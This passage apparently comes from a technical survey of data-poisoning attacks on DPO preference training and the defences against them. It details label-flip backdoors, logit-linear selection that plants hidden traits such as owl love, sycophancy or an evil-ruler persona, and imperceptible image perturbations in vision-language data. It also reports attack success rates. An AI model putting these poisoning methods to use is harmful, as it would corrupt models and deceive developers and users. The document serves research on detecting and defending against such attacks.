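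They then repeated the attack with DPO on the same data. DPO also learned from this kind of feedback, but far less strongly than KTO did, although they describe the results as comparable. Under DPO, they report an effect of 11% on multiple-choice answers relative to the untrained model, and false statements in 5% of open-ended answers.

They also found that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. When they diluted 100 examples of false financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack. This result is for multiple-choice questions. The DPO test used only one dataset size, so it cannot show whether dilution would be as ineffective there.

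Hillel and colleagues argue that the random choice keeps the gradient from vanishing, because both statements start out about equally likely. Under DPO, however, the gradient weight starts at one half for every pair, no matter how likely the statements are. The random choice is useful instead because it gets the model to write the false statement in the first place.

Teaching a model to choose a false statement from a list was also much easier than teaching it to write one. With 200 poisoned examples, KTO had little effect on open-ended questions about the invented animal. In a test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, false statements appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code, however, appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions with only 200 examples. The authors suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than overriding its knowledge.

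### Learning the false ranking without writing it

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of such a gap under DPO. Its main experiments use supervised fine-tuning, but an appendix describes two models trained by DPO on HH-RLHF with 10% of the pairs poisoned. The trigger is the topic of artificial intelligence, so it needs no special wording. In each poisoned pair, the preferred response takes a negative view of AI and the rejected one gives similar information without that view.

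| Model | Poisoned pairs ranked as the attacker wants, before and after DPO | Negative answers to new prompts, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 6.5%, 98.7% | 1%, 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.3%, 99.6% | 1%, 7% |

Both models learned the false ranking almost perfectly but seldom produced the poisoned responses. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because DPO trains relative preferences and does not directly make the preferred response likely. Any specific full response has a very small probability. If a model gives the poisoned response a probability of $e^{-100}$ and the rejected one $e^{-110}$, the poisoned one is about 22,000 times as likely, but the model will practically never write either.

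Another possible explanation is that the models memorized the poisoned pairs without learning the general rule. The rankings were measured on pairs from the training data, whereas the answers were to new prompts. Distinguishing the two explanations would require testing the rankings on new pairs or having the models answer the training prompts, and the appendix reports neither test.

The near-complete reversal is notable because Chen and colleagues found that DPO seldom reverses the reference model's ranking of two responses. The poisoned pairs here all differ in the same way, and that difference is probably easier to learn than the varied ones in ordinary preference data.

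PoisonBench compares DPO in a more controlled way with supervised training, which directly raises the probability of the poisoned response. When Fu and colleagues moved content injection to the supervised stage, the average increase in mentions rose from 4 to 86 percentage points for Phi-2 and from 43 to 95 for Llama 3 8B. Supervised poisoning is not always stronger, though. Rando and Tramèr found that supervised training on data with 5% or 10% poison did not produce a backdoor that worked on unseen harmful prompts, but adding PPO did.

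Their PPO results show a similar gap in two-stage RLHF. At 4% poison, the reward model had learned the false ranking, but the policy's answers did not reflect it. DPO uses one model to both rank and write answers, but the BenchDoor figures suggest that the gap can persist. The gap may also explain why random poison at 0.5% corrupted a reward model but had so little effect on DPO's answers. This is a conjecture, because Pathmanathan and colleagues did not report how their poisoned models ranked triggered pairs.

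An attacker who builds the model doesn't need to keep the share of poisoned data small. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave their attacker full control of training and tried shares from 5% to 100%. They used DPO with $\beta=0.01$ to make Llama 2 7B Chat speak well or badly of three topics. GPT-5 nano rated the negativity of the model's answers from 0 to 1, and the original model's score was 0.13.

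After DPO, the model's answers averaged 0.15, slightly more negative than before. Das and colleagues think DPO did not make them more positive because the original answers were already favourable, so the preferred and rejected responses hardly differed. In a log-linear policy, such pairs would have small feature differences and shift the gradient very little.

Attempts to make it more negative had uneven results. On abortion, the scores stayed between 0.13 and 0.22 regardless of how much of the data was poisoned. On Joe Biden, one run with only 5% poisoned data reached 0.61, but the same model's accuracy on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test, fell from 46% to 21%, which is below chance. That run damaged the model as a whole, and the very low $\beta$ may have contributed by letting the policy move so far. Das and colleagues did not check whether DPO had learned the poisoned rankings,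 so in the weaker runs the model may have failed either to learn them or to express them in text.

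## Attacks that leave every label truthful

An attacker can change what DPO learns while every label stays correct. A developer who has new annotators relabel a sample of the comparisons would find many flipped labels, at least on pairs where one response is clearly better, but could miss these attacks. Duplicating honest comparisons can reverse a ranking when the policy class is too limited, and researchers have since shown two other such attacks on real neural models. One selects which honest comparisons enter the dataset, and the other alters the images in correctly labelled pairs.

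### Selecting pairs to match a hidden instruction

Chat models usually accept a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, such as "You really love owls." *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make a model behave as if it had received such an instruction. The method, logit-linear selection, keeps only some of the pairs in an existing preference dataset.

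A teacher model $\pi_T$ decides which ones. If $s$ is the hidden instruction, the score of a pair is

$$\mathrm{score}=\log\frac{\pi_T(y_w\mid x,s)}{\pi_T(y_l\mid x,s)}-\log\frac{\pi_T(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_T(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The score measures how much the instruction increases the teacher's preference for the response that annotators chose. If the log-odds of that response are 2.0 without the instruction and 2.5 with it, the score is 0.5. The attacker divides each score by response length and keeps the pairs with the highest results. Scoring a pair requires four log-probabilities and no gradients.

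Logit-linear selection never flips labels. The attacker discards pairs with negative scores, according to Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of seminar slides on the method. An attacker willing to flip labels could also exploit pairs with very negative scores, though, because swapping the two responses would reverse the sign of the score.

Each remaining label is truthful, but together they are not a fair sample. Suppose ten annotators compare responses A and B, eight prefer A, and the dataset lists their labels separately. If the hidden instruction favours B, the eight labels for A have negative scores and the two for B have positive ones. The attacker can keep those two and drop the rest, so DPO trains on a unanimous preference for B. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so the attacker usually has to select across pairs. Among many comparisons that differ in the same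 respect, the attacker keeps those where the annotator happened to choose what the instruction favours.

### Why DPO imitates the instruction

The score has the same form as the quantity inside DPO's sigmoid. It is the difference between two log-ratios, with the instructed teacher in place of the trained policy and the uninstructed teacher in place of the reference policy. If the victim starts from the same model as the teacher, giving it the instruction would therefore lower the DPO loss on every selected pair. Training can lower that loss only by changing the weights, and one way to do so is to make the victim behave as if it had been given the instruction.

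A model could also fit the selected pairs in other ways, for example by memorizing them. To explain why imitation should carry over to unrelated prompts, Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that language models are approximately log-linear in the following sense:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x,s)\approx\phi(s)^{\top}\psi(x,y).$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is a vector for the system prompt and $\psi(x,y)$ is a vector for the prompt and response. The vector for an empty system prompt, $\phi(\varnothing)$, serves as the parameters $\theta$ in a log-linear policy. Shetty (2026), who co-wrote the paper, says in lecture slides about it, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, that vectors of about 10,000 dimensions capture most of the structure in modern models' log-probabilities.

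Let $v=\phi(s)-\phi(\varnothing)$ be the shift that the instruction causes, and let $\Delta\psi_i$ be the vector of the preferred response in pair $i$ minus that of the rejected one. The score of the pair is then approximately $v^{\top}\Delta\psi_i$. Lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, add the working assumption that fine-tuning mainly moves $\phi(\varnothing)$ and leaves $\psi$ almost unchanged. At the start of DPO every pair has the same weight, so the first gradient step moves $\phi(\varnothing)$ in the direction of $\sum_i\Delta\psi_i$. The overlap between this direction and the instruction's is

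$$v^{\top}\sum_i\Delta\psi_i\approx\sum_i\mathrm{score}_i,$$

which is positive because every selected score is positive.

The individual scores can be tiny. In 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.01. If an attacker started with 740,000 pairs whose feature differences were random and equal in length, and kept the 25,000 best aligned with $v$, their average cosine with $v$ would be only about 0.022. Hardly any would look related to the instruction. But their components along $v$ add up while the rest mostly cancel, so the sum of all 25,000 would have a cosine of about 0.96 with $v$, compared with typically about 0.01 for 25,000 pairs chosen at random. The effect should be weaker in practice because real feature differences within a dataset share some directions. Aden-Ali and colleagues expect the method to work better on preference data than on ordinary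 fine-tuning examples because differences between responses point in more varied directions.

Shetty also states the paper's main theorem informally. If the teacher is close to the reference policy and the vectors $\psi$ stay fixed, any policy that nearly minimizes the DPO loss on the selected subset shifts its preferences in a way that correlates with the shift the instruction would cause. The correlation is measured over all pairs in the original dataset, including the discarded ones.

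A correlation between rankings does not guarantee that the model will write about owls. In Wu and colleagues' tests, models learned false rankings almost perfectly but seldom produced the poisoned responses. The log-linear assumption is also an empirical regularity that need not hold for every transformer, and the Stanford slides leave open whether it explains these effects.

### Which traits transferred

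Aden-Ali and colleagues tested the method on Tülu 2.5, a collection of preference data for training helpful assistants. They scored the pairs with OLMo 2 7B Instruct, kept the highest-scoring tenth, and removed examples directly related to the hidden instruction. They then trained models on what remained. The trained models received no system prompt.

The experiments covered three kinds of trait:

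- **A favourite animal.** The instruction told the teacher to bring up a particular animal in everything it wrote, and the researchers removed all pairs that mentioned the animal. They then counted how often the trained model mentioned it in answers to ten general-knowledge prompts, with 100 samples of each. One model, asked about personal budgeting, compared unexpected bills to an elephant in the bushes.
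- **Another language.** The instruction told the teacher to answer only in a language such as Spanish. The training pairs were all in English, but the trained model answered in the other language.
- **A hostile persona.** The instruction described an evil ruler who wanted to subordinate humanity. Another language model judged how many of the trained model's answers were misaligned.

The language result is the clearest sign that DPO can promote text that appears in none of the compared responses. A reviewer who read every selected pair would find no Spanish.

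According to *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, the effect of a selected subset persists across models with different architectures. In earlier work on subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from unrelated text, such as number sequences, written by another model that has the trait, but Anthropic found that such sequences did not reliably pass on an animal preference when the two models were built on different base models. Syla and Li attribute the wider transfer of selected pairs to the vectors $\psi$, which they assume are roughly shared across models.

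In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) repeated the selection with a smaller teacher, OLMo 2 1B Instruct. They chose 25,000 of 740,000 Tülu 2.5 pairs to transmit either sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, or misalignment. They then used DPO to train the teacher itself and four other models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Rnj-1. Models trained on the selected pairs showed the intended trait more strongly than both the original models and models trained on random pairs. The comparison with random pairs rules out DPO training in general as the cause.

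The attacker in these experiments controls much more of the training data than an attacker who flips labels. The attacker discarded at least 90% of the original dataset, and the models trained only on the rest. Someone who publishes a "filtered" version of a popular dataset could do this, but an ordinary annotator could not. A developer who trained on the full original dataset would avoid the attack.

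### A higher β can strengthen the effect

Training settings affect how strongly a trait transfers. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) applied logit-linear selection to several datasets with the instruction "You really love owls", using OLMo 2 1B as both teacher and student. On 15,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, raising $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the preference for owls in every configuration, from small adapters to full fine-tuning. At $\beta=0.02$, the models barely acquired the preference.

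This is the opposite of what Pathmanathan and colleagues found for backdoors, which became stronger as $\beta$ fell. Feng and colleagues suggest that regularization favours simple solutions, and that a single shift towards owls fits the pairs more simply than many separate adjustments. The geometry of the selected data is consistent with this, since the pairs share the instruction's direction. A developer who raised $\beta$ to limit the damage from false labels might therefore make this attack more effective, although the tests used only one small model and one kind of trait.

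Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the strongest transfer for each configuration, so their results show how strong the attack can be rather than what a typical training run would produce. Evidence about adapter size is mixed. Feng and colleagues found that wherever the preference transferred, low-rank adapters acquired it more strongly than full fine-tuning did. *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank*, a LessWrong post, reports a similar experiment with DPO in which transfer grew with rank.

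### Would a reward model have stopped the selection?

Logit-linear selection exploits the assumption that the labels in the dataset appear in Bradley-Terry proportions. Even if the original annotators followed that model perfectly, the attacker changes these proportions by keeping or dropping comparisons depending on which response won. The selection also relies on features shared between responses, which carry the effect from the selected pairs to unrelated prompts.

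Logit-linear selection changes the win rates, unlike duplicating comparisons in their original proportions. A separate reward model would not restore the missing labels. In the example with ten annotators, it would be trained on the same data as DPO, with two labels for B and none for A.

Two-stage RLHF would produce the same policy from the selected subset as DPO if the policy were log-linear and the reward model were linear, with the same features and matching penalties. Real reward models could behave differently, since a subset chosen by a language model's log-probabilities might have less effect on a model that scores finished responses. Reinforcement learning might also weaken the effect if the policy rarely mentioned owls at the start. None of these papers tests this on a separate reward model.

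### Recovering the instruction from the data

Hu and colleagues developed SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), a method for detecting hidden traits. SALVE keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for the system prompt that gives the lowest loss on a suspicious dataset, using the DPO loss for preference data. Since the attacker selected pairs on which the hidden instruction lowers that loss, that instruction or a similar one should be a good solution.

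Searching over all possible texts is impractical, so SALVE first replaces the system prompt with 256 adjustable vectors and trains them by gradient descent. It then asks the model to write out its system prompt, which turns the vectors into readable text. The model's first answer is often generic or confused, so SALVE builds the text sentence by sentence. By default, each round generates 16 possible next sentences for each of four partial prompts and keeps the four results with the lowest loss on a fixed batch of 256 training examples. After 12 rounds, SALVE returns the best prompt found in any round.

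Hu and colleagues scored each recovered prompt by giving it to a language model acting as an auditor, which made five predictions about how the trained model's behaviour might have changed. Another language model judged whether any prediction matched the hidden trait. They repeated this ten times for each prompt, and its score was the share of runs with a match.

They ran SALVE three times for each combination of model and trait. For almost all the models, at least one run produced a prompt with a high score. On randomly selected preference data, the prompts were nearly always generic and scored close to zero. One prompt recovered from the misalignment data described a malevolent AI whose purpose was to cause suffering. Another, from the sycophancy data, contained a promise to give only compliments, followed by an unrelated warning about carbohydrates.

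SALVE often worked on models other than the one that selected the pairs, so a developer does not need to know which teacher the attacker used. It also requires only the starting model, so the developer can check the data before DPO begins. This partly makes up for DPO having no reward model to inspect.

These results are promising but do not establish how reliable the check would be in practice. A developer who does not know the hidden trait must decide which prompt to believe, so a high score in one run out of three is less useful to them. SALVE seldom produced a sycophantic or malicious instruction from random subsets, but it might produce a prompt that resembles sycophancy from a dataset that someone has honestly filtered for politeness. Hu and colleagues warn that a single prompt may capture only a dataset's most obvious effect, and that they tested only datasets built to contain hidden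 traits.

SALVE had a clearer success rate on number sequences written by a model told to love a particular animal, where 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the animal. For such data, Hu and colleagues prove that the original instruction gives the lowest possible expected loss. Their corresponding result for preference data uses probabilities based on the selection scores in place of the ordinary labels, so it does not directly cover the subsets in their experiments.

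### Correct labels on altered images

Developers also use DPO to train vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Each comparison then includes an image as well as a written prompt. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) show that an attacker can alter only the image and leave the prompt, both responses and the label unchanged.

One attack aims to make a model call red traffic lights green. The attacker contributes photographs of green lights, each with a preferred response that calls the light green and a rejected one that calls it red. A human checking the pair would agree with the label. However, the attacker has changed each pixel's colour values by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, in a pattern designed so that training on the pair also changes the model's answers about other images. After training, the model misdescribes red lights in unaltered photographs, so the attack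 needs no trigger.

The attacker needs the model's weights from before DPO, which are public for open-weight models, and the ability to add pairs to the training data. Jian and Yang mixed the poisoned pairs with 12,283 clean ones, so a 2% attack used about 246 pairs and a 5% attack about 614. They trained for two passes with $\beta=0.1$. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-2B gave the attacker's answer on 200 new images for each task.

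| Added to the clean data | Trump identified as Biden (2% poison) | Red car called blue (5% poison) | Red light called green (2% poison) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Correct labels, random pixel changes | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| False labels, unaltered images | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |
| Correct labels, designed pixel changes | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |

The altered images were about as effective as false labels. Random changes of the same maximum size had almost no effect, so the attack depends on the pattern of the changes. The larger Qwen3-VL-8B was more vulnerable on the car task, at 86.0% with 5% poison, but Jian and Yang found no consistent relation between model size and vulnerability.

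The attack caused little other damage. After the traffic-light attack, Qwen3-VL-2B still described 97.2% of green lights correctly. With 5% poison, its score fell from 37.9% to 37.6% on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their photographs, and from 57.6% to 57.3% on GQA, a test of visual reasoning. A developer who relied on general benchmarks would probably miss the attack.

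Jian and Yang describe the changes as imperceptible. Their main evidence is a set of image-similarity measures and a GPT-6 model's comparison of the content of the original and altered images. On structural similarity, a common measure where 1 means identical, the altered images scored 0.87 to 0.90. A test of whether human annotators could pick out the altered images would be stronger evidence.

They also prove a sufficient condition for the model to favour the false answer, on average across the attacker's example images. The condition requires a smaller share of poisoned data when each poisoned pair pushes the model more strongly towards that answer. The proof assumes smooth functions and plain gradient descent, but the experiments used the AdamW optimizer, so the proof does not guarantee the measured success rates.

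### Would a reward model have resisted the altered images?

DPOison-VL works because a real policy, unlike the idealized one, cannot set every probability separately. If a model could adjust its answers to each image independently, training on a pair about an altered green light would not affect its answers about red lights. A neural network uses the same weights for both, so training on one can change the other. The attack also benefits from poor coverage, because the clean data contained general image descriptions and yes-or-no questions about objects, few of which would have corrected a mistake about the colour of a traffic light.

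A vision-language reward model also shares its weights across images, so it has the same weakness in principle. In the matched log-linear setting, two-stage RLHF would again learn the same policy as DPO from the altered pairs. But the attacker in these experiments designed the pixel changes around how DPO updates one particular policy. A reward model with a different output layer would respond differently to the changes, perhaps less strongly. Jian and Yang report that their attack can transfer between models, which suggests that this difference might not fully protect a reward model.

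Reinforcement learning could add some protection, because a corrupted reward model could reward the mistake only if training included red lights and the policy described some of them as green. Jian and Yang's main experiments use only standard DPO, so they don't test whether either stage would stop the attack. Screening the labels with an accurate reward model would not help, because the labels are all correct.

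## Training methods that tolerate corrupted labels

DPO assumes that every label is sampled from the Bradley-Terry model. Several training methods use a weaker assumption, for example that a known fraction of the labels was flipped at random, or that an attacker flipped at most $K$ of them. Each method's guarantee holds only for attacks that satisfy its assumption.

### Correcting for random flips

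In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) assume that each label is independently wrong with the same known probability $f$, which is below one half. They construct a loss whose average over these errors equals the DPO loss on the true labels.

Let $\ell$ be a pair's DPO loss under its true label and $\ell'$ its loss under the opposite label. The developer sees only the recorded label, so take $a$ times the loss on that label plus $b$ times the loss on its reverse. Averaged over the random errors, this comes to

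$$(1-f)(a\ell+b\ell')+f(a\ell'+b\ell).$$

It equals $\ell$ for every policy if $a(1-f)+bf=1$ and $af+b(1-f)=0$. Solving these equations gives the robust DPO (rDPO) loss:

$$\ell_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-f)\,\ell_{\text{recorded}}-f\,\ell_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2f}.$$

Reversing a label adds the implicit reward gap $s$ to the loss, so the rDPO loss is the ordinary loss minus $\tfrac{f}{1-2f}s$. The extra term adds a constant to every pair's gradient weight, which never exceeds 1 in ordinary DPO. The constant is 0.125 at $f=0.1$ and 2 at $f=0.4$.

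If a share $q$ of a pair's labels favours response A, rDPO behaves as if the share were

$$\frac12+\frac{q-\frac12}{1-2f}.$$

Suppose annotators prefer A 80% of the time and 10% of labels flip at random. The expected share for A falls to 74%, and the correction restores it to 80%.

The same formula shows why the guarantee doesn't cover flips chosen by an attacker. The correction enlarges any majority in the labels, including a false one. Suppose an attacker flips 10% of a dataset's labels but concentrates on one pair, changing its labels from 8–2 in favor of A to 4–6. With $f=0.1$, rDPO adjusts A's share from 40% to 37.5%. At $\beta=0.1$ and with an even reference policy, the odds against A are 58 to 1 under DPO and 165 to 1 under rDPO.

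When a pair has only one label, the preferred response's share is 100%. The correction raises this above 100%, so the loss on that pair falls without limit as the gap grows. The theorems avoid this by limiting the length of the parameter vector. For log-linear policies whose data cover every feature direction, the estimation error is then of order $\tfrac{1}{1-2f}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of comparisons. Matching the accuracy of DPO on clean data takes about $1/(1-2f)^2$ times as many comparisons, or 25 times as many at $f=0.4$.

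Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO by training GPT-2 large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. After they flipped 40% of 10,000 labels at random, rDPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while DPO on the flipped labels reached 0.88. On HH-RLHF, with an assumed flip rate of 10%, rDPO improved Llama 2 7B's win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO.

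They also compared rDPO with conservative DPO, which adds a share $f$ of the reversed loss instead of subtracting it. This pulls each pair's labels towards an equal split and gives even a unanimous pair a finite optimum, but it biases the result when errors are random. Conservative DPO reached 0.83 in the film-review test.

The correction can also be applied to the loss of a reward model, where it raised the average reward after PPO from 0.78 to 0.94.

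### Limiting the influence of each pair

IPO, the squared-error method of Azar and colleagues, limits how far any pair's labels can move the policy, without assuming anything about how labels go wrong. If a share $q$ of the labels favours A, the IPO loss on that pair is smallest when the two log-ratios differ by $(2q-1)/(2\beta)$. At $\beta=0.1$ with an even reference policy, eight of ten labels favouring A gives odds of 20 to 1, and flipping one of those eight lowers the odds to about 7 to 1. Under DPO, the same flip lowers the odds from 1,050,000 to 1 to 4,800 to 1.

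IPO limits the size of the reversal, but four flips are still enough to reverse the preference. It also doesn't make attacks harder to plan. If $h$ is the difference between the log-ratios, a flip changes the loss from $(\beta h-\tfrac12)^2$ to $(\beta h+\tfrac12)^2$, adding $2\beta h$. For a log-linear policy this term is linear in the parameters, so each flip shifts the gradient by a constant vector, as it does under DPO. Because the loss is quadratic, each flip also moves the final parameters by a fixed amount whenever the minimum is unique. In the film-review test with 40% random flips, IPO reached 0.82, below ordinary DPO.

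Distributionally robust methods aim to perform well on every data distribution within some distance of the observed one. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) applies this idea to DPO. One of its experiments added poor responses to the supervised stage that produces the reference policy but did not change the preference data. At $\beta=0.1$, the degraded reference policy led to lower rewards at the same KL divergence from the reference, up to a divergence of about 10. Beyond that, the rewards were about equal.

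The method it proposes, DR-DPO, minimizes

$$-\beta'\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_i e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}\Big),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the DPO loss on comparison $i$ and $\beta'$ is a separate setting. At $\beta'=1$, $e^{-\ell_i}$ is the probability that the policy's implicit reward gives to the recorded label. DR-DPO therefore maximizes the average of these probabilities, whereas DPO maximizes the average of their logarithms. One label that the model considers nearly impossible can cost DPO any amount, but it can lower the average probability by at most $1/N$. The drawback, as Yang and colleagues point out, is that difficult honest comparisons also have high losses. If a model has fitted the false labels, DR-DPO will discount the honest ones that contradict them.

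WDPO and KLDPO guard against shifts in the population, such as a change in which annotators the data represent. KLDPO reweights the data to emphasize comparisons with high loss. Reweighting cannot restore an honest label that an attacker has replaced, so KLDPO protects against unbalanced data but not against flipped labels on pairs that were labeled only once. WDPO allows for small changes in the features, which for a log-linear policy amounts to an extra penalty on moving away from the reference parameters.

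### Removing the pairs that could do the most damage

In their paper on robust DPO, Yang and colleagues assume only that the attacker flipped at most $K$ of $N$ labels. The attacker may choose any labels. For each pair, the defender computes an impact score,

$$I_i=\beta\,\lVert\Delta\psi_i\rVert,$$

which is the length of the constant gradient shift that a flip would cause. A flip only reverses the sign of the feature difference $\Delta\psi_i$, so the score is the same whether or not the label is false. The defender can compute all the scores before training, without knowing the attacker's target.

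Trim-K removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores, whether or not their labels are false, and runs DPO on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the pair at rank $r\le K$ a weight of $e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how gradually the weights rise. All lower-ranked pairs have a weight of 1. In the main experiment, $K=48{,}000$ and $\tau=20{,}000$, so weights rise from 0.09 for the top pair to almost 1 at rank $K$.

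The analysis compares the gradient of the trimmed, poisoned data with the gradient of the full, honest data. The difference has two parts. Removing pairs changes the gradient even if every label is honest, which is the trimming bias. Any flipped pairs that remain add their own shifts, which are the surviving attack effect. If $I_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest score, the main theorem for Trim-K bounds the length of the total difference by

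$$\underbrace{\frac{K\,I_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}I_{(j)}}{N}}_{\text{trimming bias}}+\underbrace{\frac{K\,I_{(K+1)}}{N-K}}_{\text{surviving attack}}.$$

This holds for every set of at most $K$ flips, whereas the impossibility certificates from the attack papers each apply to one target. Dividing by the minimum curvature $\mu$ of the trimmed loss bounds the distance between the defended parameters and those of clean DPO, for any length of training. Half the square of that distance bounds the KL divergence between the two policies. These two bounds assume a log-linear policy, full-batch gradient descent from the same starting point, and training that stays within a fixed distance of the reference parameters. The retained feature differences must also cover every direction in which the parameters move.

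The bound never gives Trim-K a better gradient guarantee than using no defence. Without a defence, $K$ flips can shift the average gradient by at most $\sum_{j\le K}I_{(j)}/N$, and that sum is already part of the first term above. The same is true of the bound for Soft-Trim-K. Trimming can still help in practice, because honest gradients partly cancel and the actual trimming bias may be far below its limit. Yang and colleagues say that their theorem does not rank methods.

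The bound on the parameters is also very loose. In the main experiment, $\beta=1$, each response has 384 features, and $K$ is 30% of $N$, so the surviving-attack term is $0.43\,I_{(K+1)}$. If the feature differences span all 384 dimensions, $\mu$ is at most $I_{(K+1)}^2/1536$. No score exceeds 2, so the distance bound is at least 329, even with no trimming bias. The distances measured for Trim-K ranged from 8 to 33.

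Yang and colleagues also add the quadratic penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$ to increase the curvature. The penalty limits the effect of an attack but moves the policy away from the clean DPO solution even without an attack.

### Results on human preferences

The main test used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences. The random attack flipped 48,000 labels, and the highest-score attack flipped the 48,000 pairs with the largest impact scores. The targeted attack used the greedy search to aim for the honest policy reflected through the reference policy. The defender knew the exact number of flips. The table gives the KL divergence from the clean DPO policy over sets of 100 candidate responses, which measures closeness to that policy, not response quality.

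| Method | No attack | Random | Highest-score | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
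| DR-DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Each method did best when the attack matched its assumption. rDPO was the best defence against random flips but nearly quadrupled the damage from the targeted attack, which fits its tendency to enlarge false majorities. Trim-K was the best defence against the highest-score attack, where it removed exactly the flipped pairs, so its remaining error came entirely from trimming bias.

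Against the targeted attack, Trim-K without the penalty was worse than no defence. It removed 20,232 flipped pairs, 42% of the total, along with 27,768 honest ones. Adding the penalty to ordinary DPO accounted for most of the improvement, and trimming reduced the divergence by a further 9%. Removing the same number of pairs at random worked less well than using the impact scores under the targeted attack, but slightly better with random flips or clean data.

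WDPO and KLDPO diverged least from clean DPO under the targeted attack, but they diverged almost as much when there was no attack. The drawback of their stability is therefore that they learn something different from DPO even on honest data.

The parameter distances are less encouraging than the KL figures. The reference policy lies halfway between the clean parameters and the attacker's target, which are 40.3 apart, so the model started training about 20.2 from the clean parameters. After the targeted attack, Trim-K with the penalty ended 21.2 away, slightly further than where it started.

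Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack with smaller budgets on 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. The KL figures from these runs cover only the two responses in each held-out pair, so they cannot be compared with those above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
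| Stanford Human Preferences | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

When 5% of the labels were flipped, the penalty did more harm than the attack. At 30%, the penalty helped considerably, while trimming added little. Trim-K without the penalty did not clearly beat undefended DPO on any dataset at any budget tested. These defences therefore gave almost no protection against an attacker who flips 5% of the labels, who is more realistic than one who flips 30%.

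### When the defender guesses K wrongly

In practice, a defender does not know how many labels are false. The guarantee no longer applies if $K$ is too low, and the defender discards honest data if it is too high. With 160,000 clean comparisons and an assumed $K$ of 48,000, the KL divergence from clean DPO was 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K.

Another test fixed a 20% targeted attack and varied the assumed share from 0 to 32%. On HH-RLHF, Trim-K's divergence rose from 0.082 to 0.110 over that range, but with the penalty it hardly changed, from 0.064 to 0.063. Yang and colleagues also let the defender choose $K$ by comparing each policy with the clean one on held-out pairs. For Trim-K without the penalty, the best $K$ was zero in eight of nine runs. A real defender could not make this comparison, because it requires a model trained on clean labels.

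Yang and colleagues tested a nonlinear policy using the network with eight hidden units. With 30% of labels flipped, the divergence was 0.213 for DPO, 0.141 for DPO with the penalty, 0.297 for Trim-K and 0.115 for Trim-K with the penalty. Impact scores change as such a network trains, and recomputing them every 500 steps lowered the divergence for Trim-K with the penalty to 0.106. The theorems do not cover nonlinear policies, because the loss may have several minima. The defence was not tested on a full language model.

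### Defences that keep a reward model

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes a stronger attacker, who can change a share $\alpha$ of the comparisons in any way, including the responses' features. Its method, trimmed maximum likelihood, alternates between selecting the $(1-\alpha)N$ comparisons that are most probable under the current linear reward model and refitting the model to them, until the fit stops improving. Unlike Trim-K, it uses the labels to decide which comparisons to drop.

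When the data cover only some feature directions, the method also builds a set of plausible rewards around the fitted one and looks for a policy that does well under the least favourable of them. The upper bound on lost reward grows almost in proportion to $\alpha$ if the data cover every direction, as $\alpha^{1/4}$ if they cover only those the comparison policy needs, and as $\sqrt\alpha$ under another coverage condition. At 1% corruption, these factors are about 0.01, 0.32 and 0.1, before multiplying by constants that can be large. The experiments were preliminary simulations in a grid world, and Mandal and colleagues leave tests on language models to future work.

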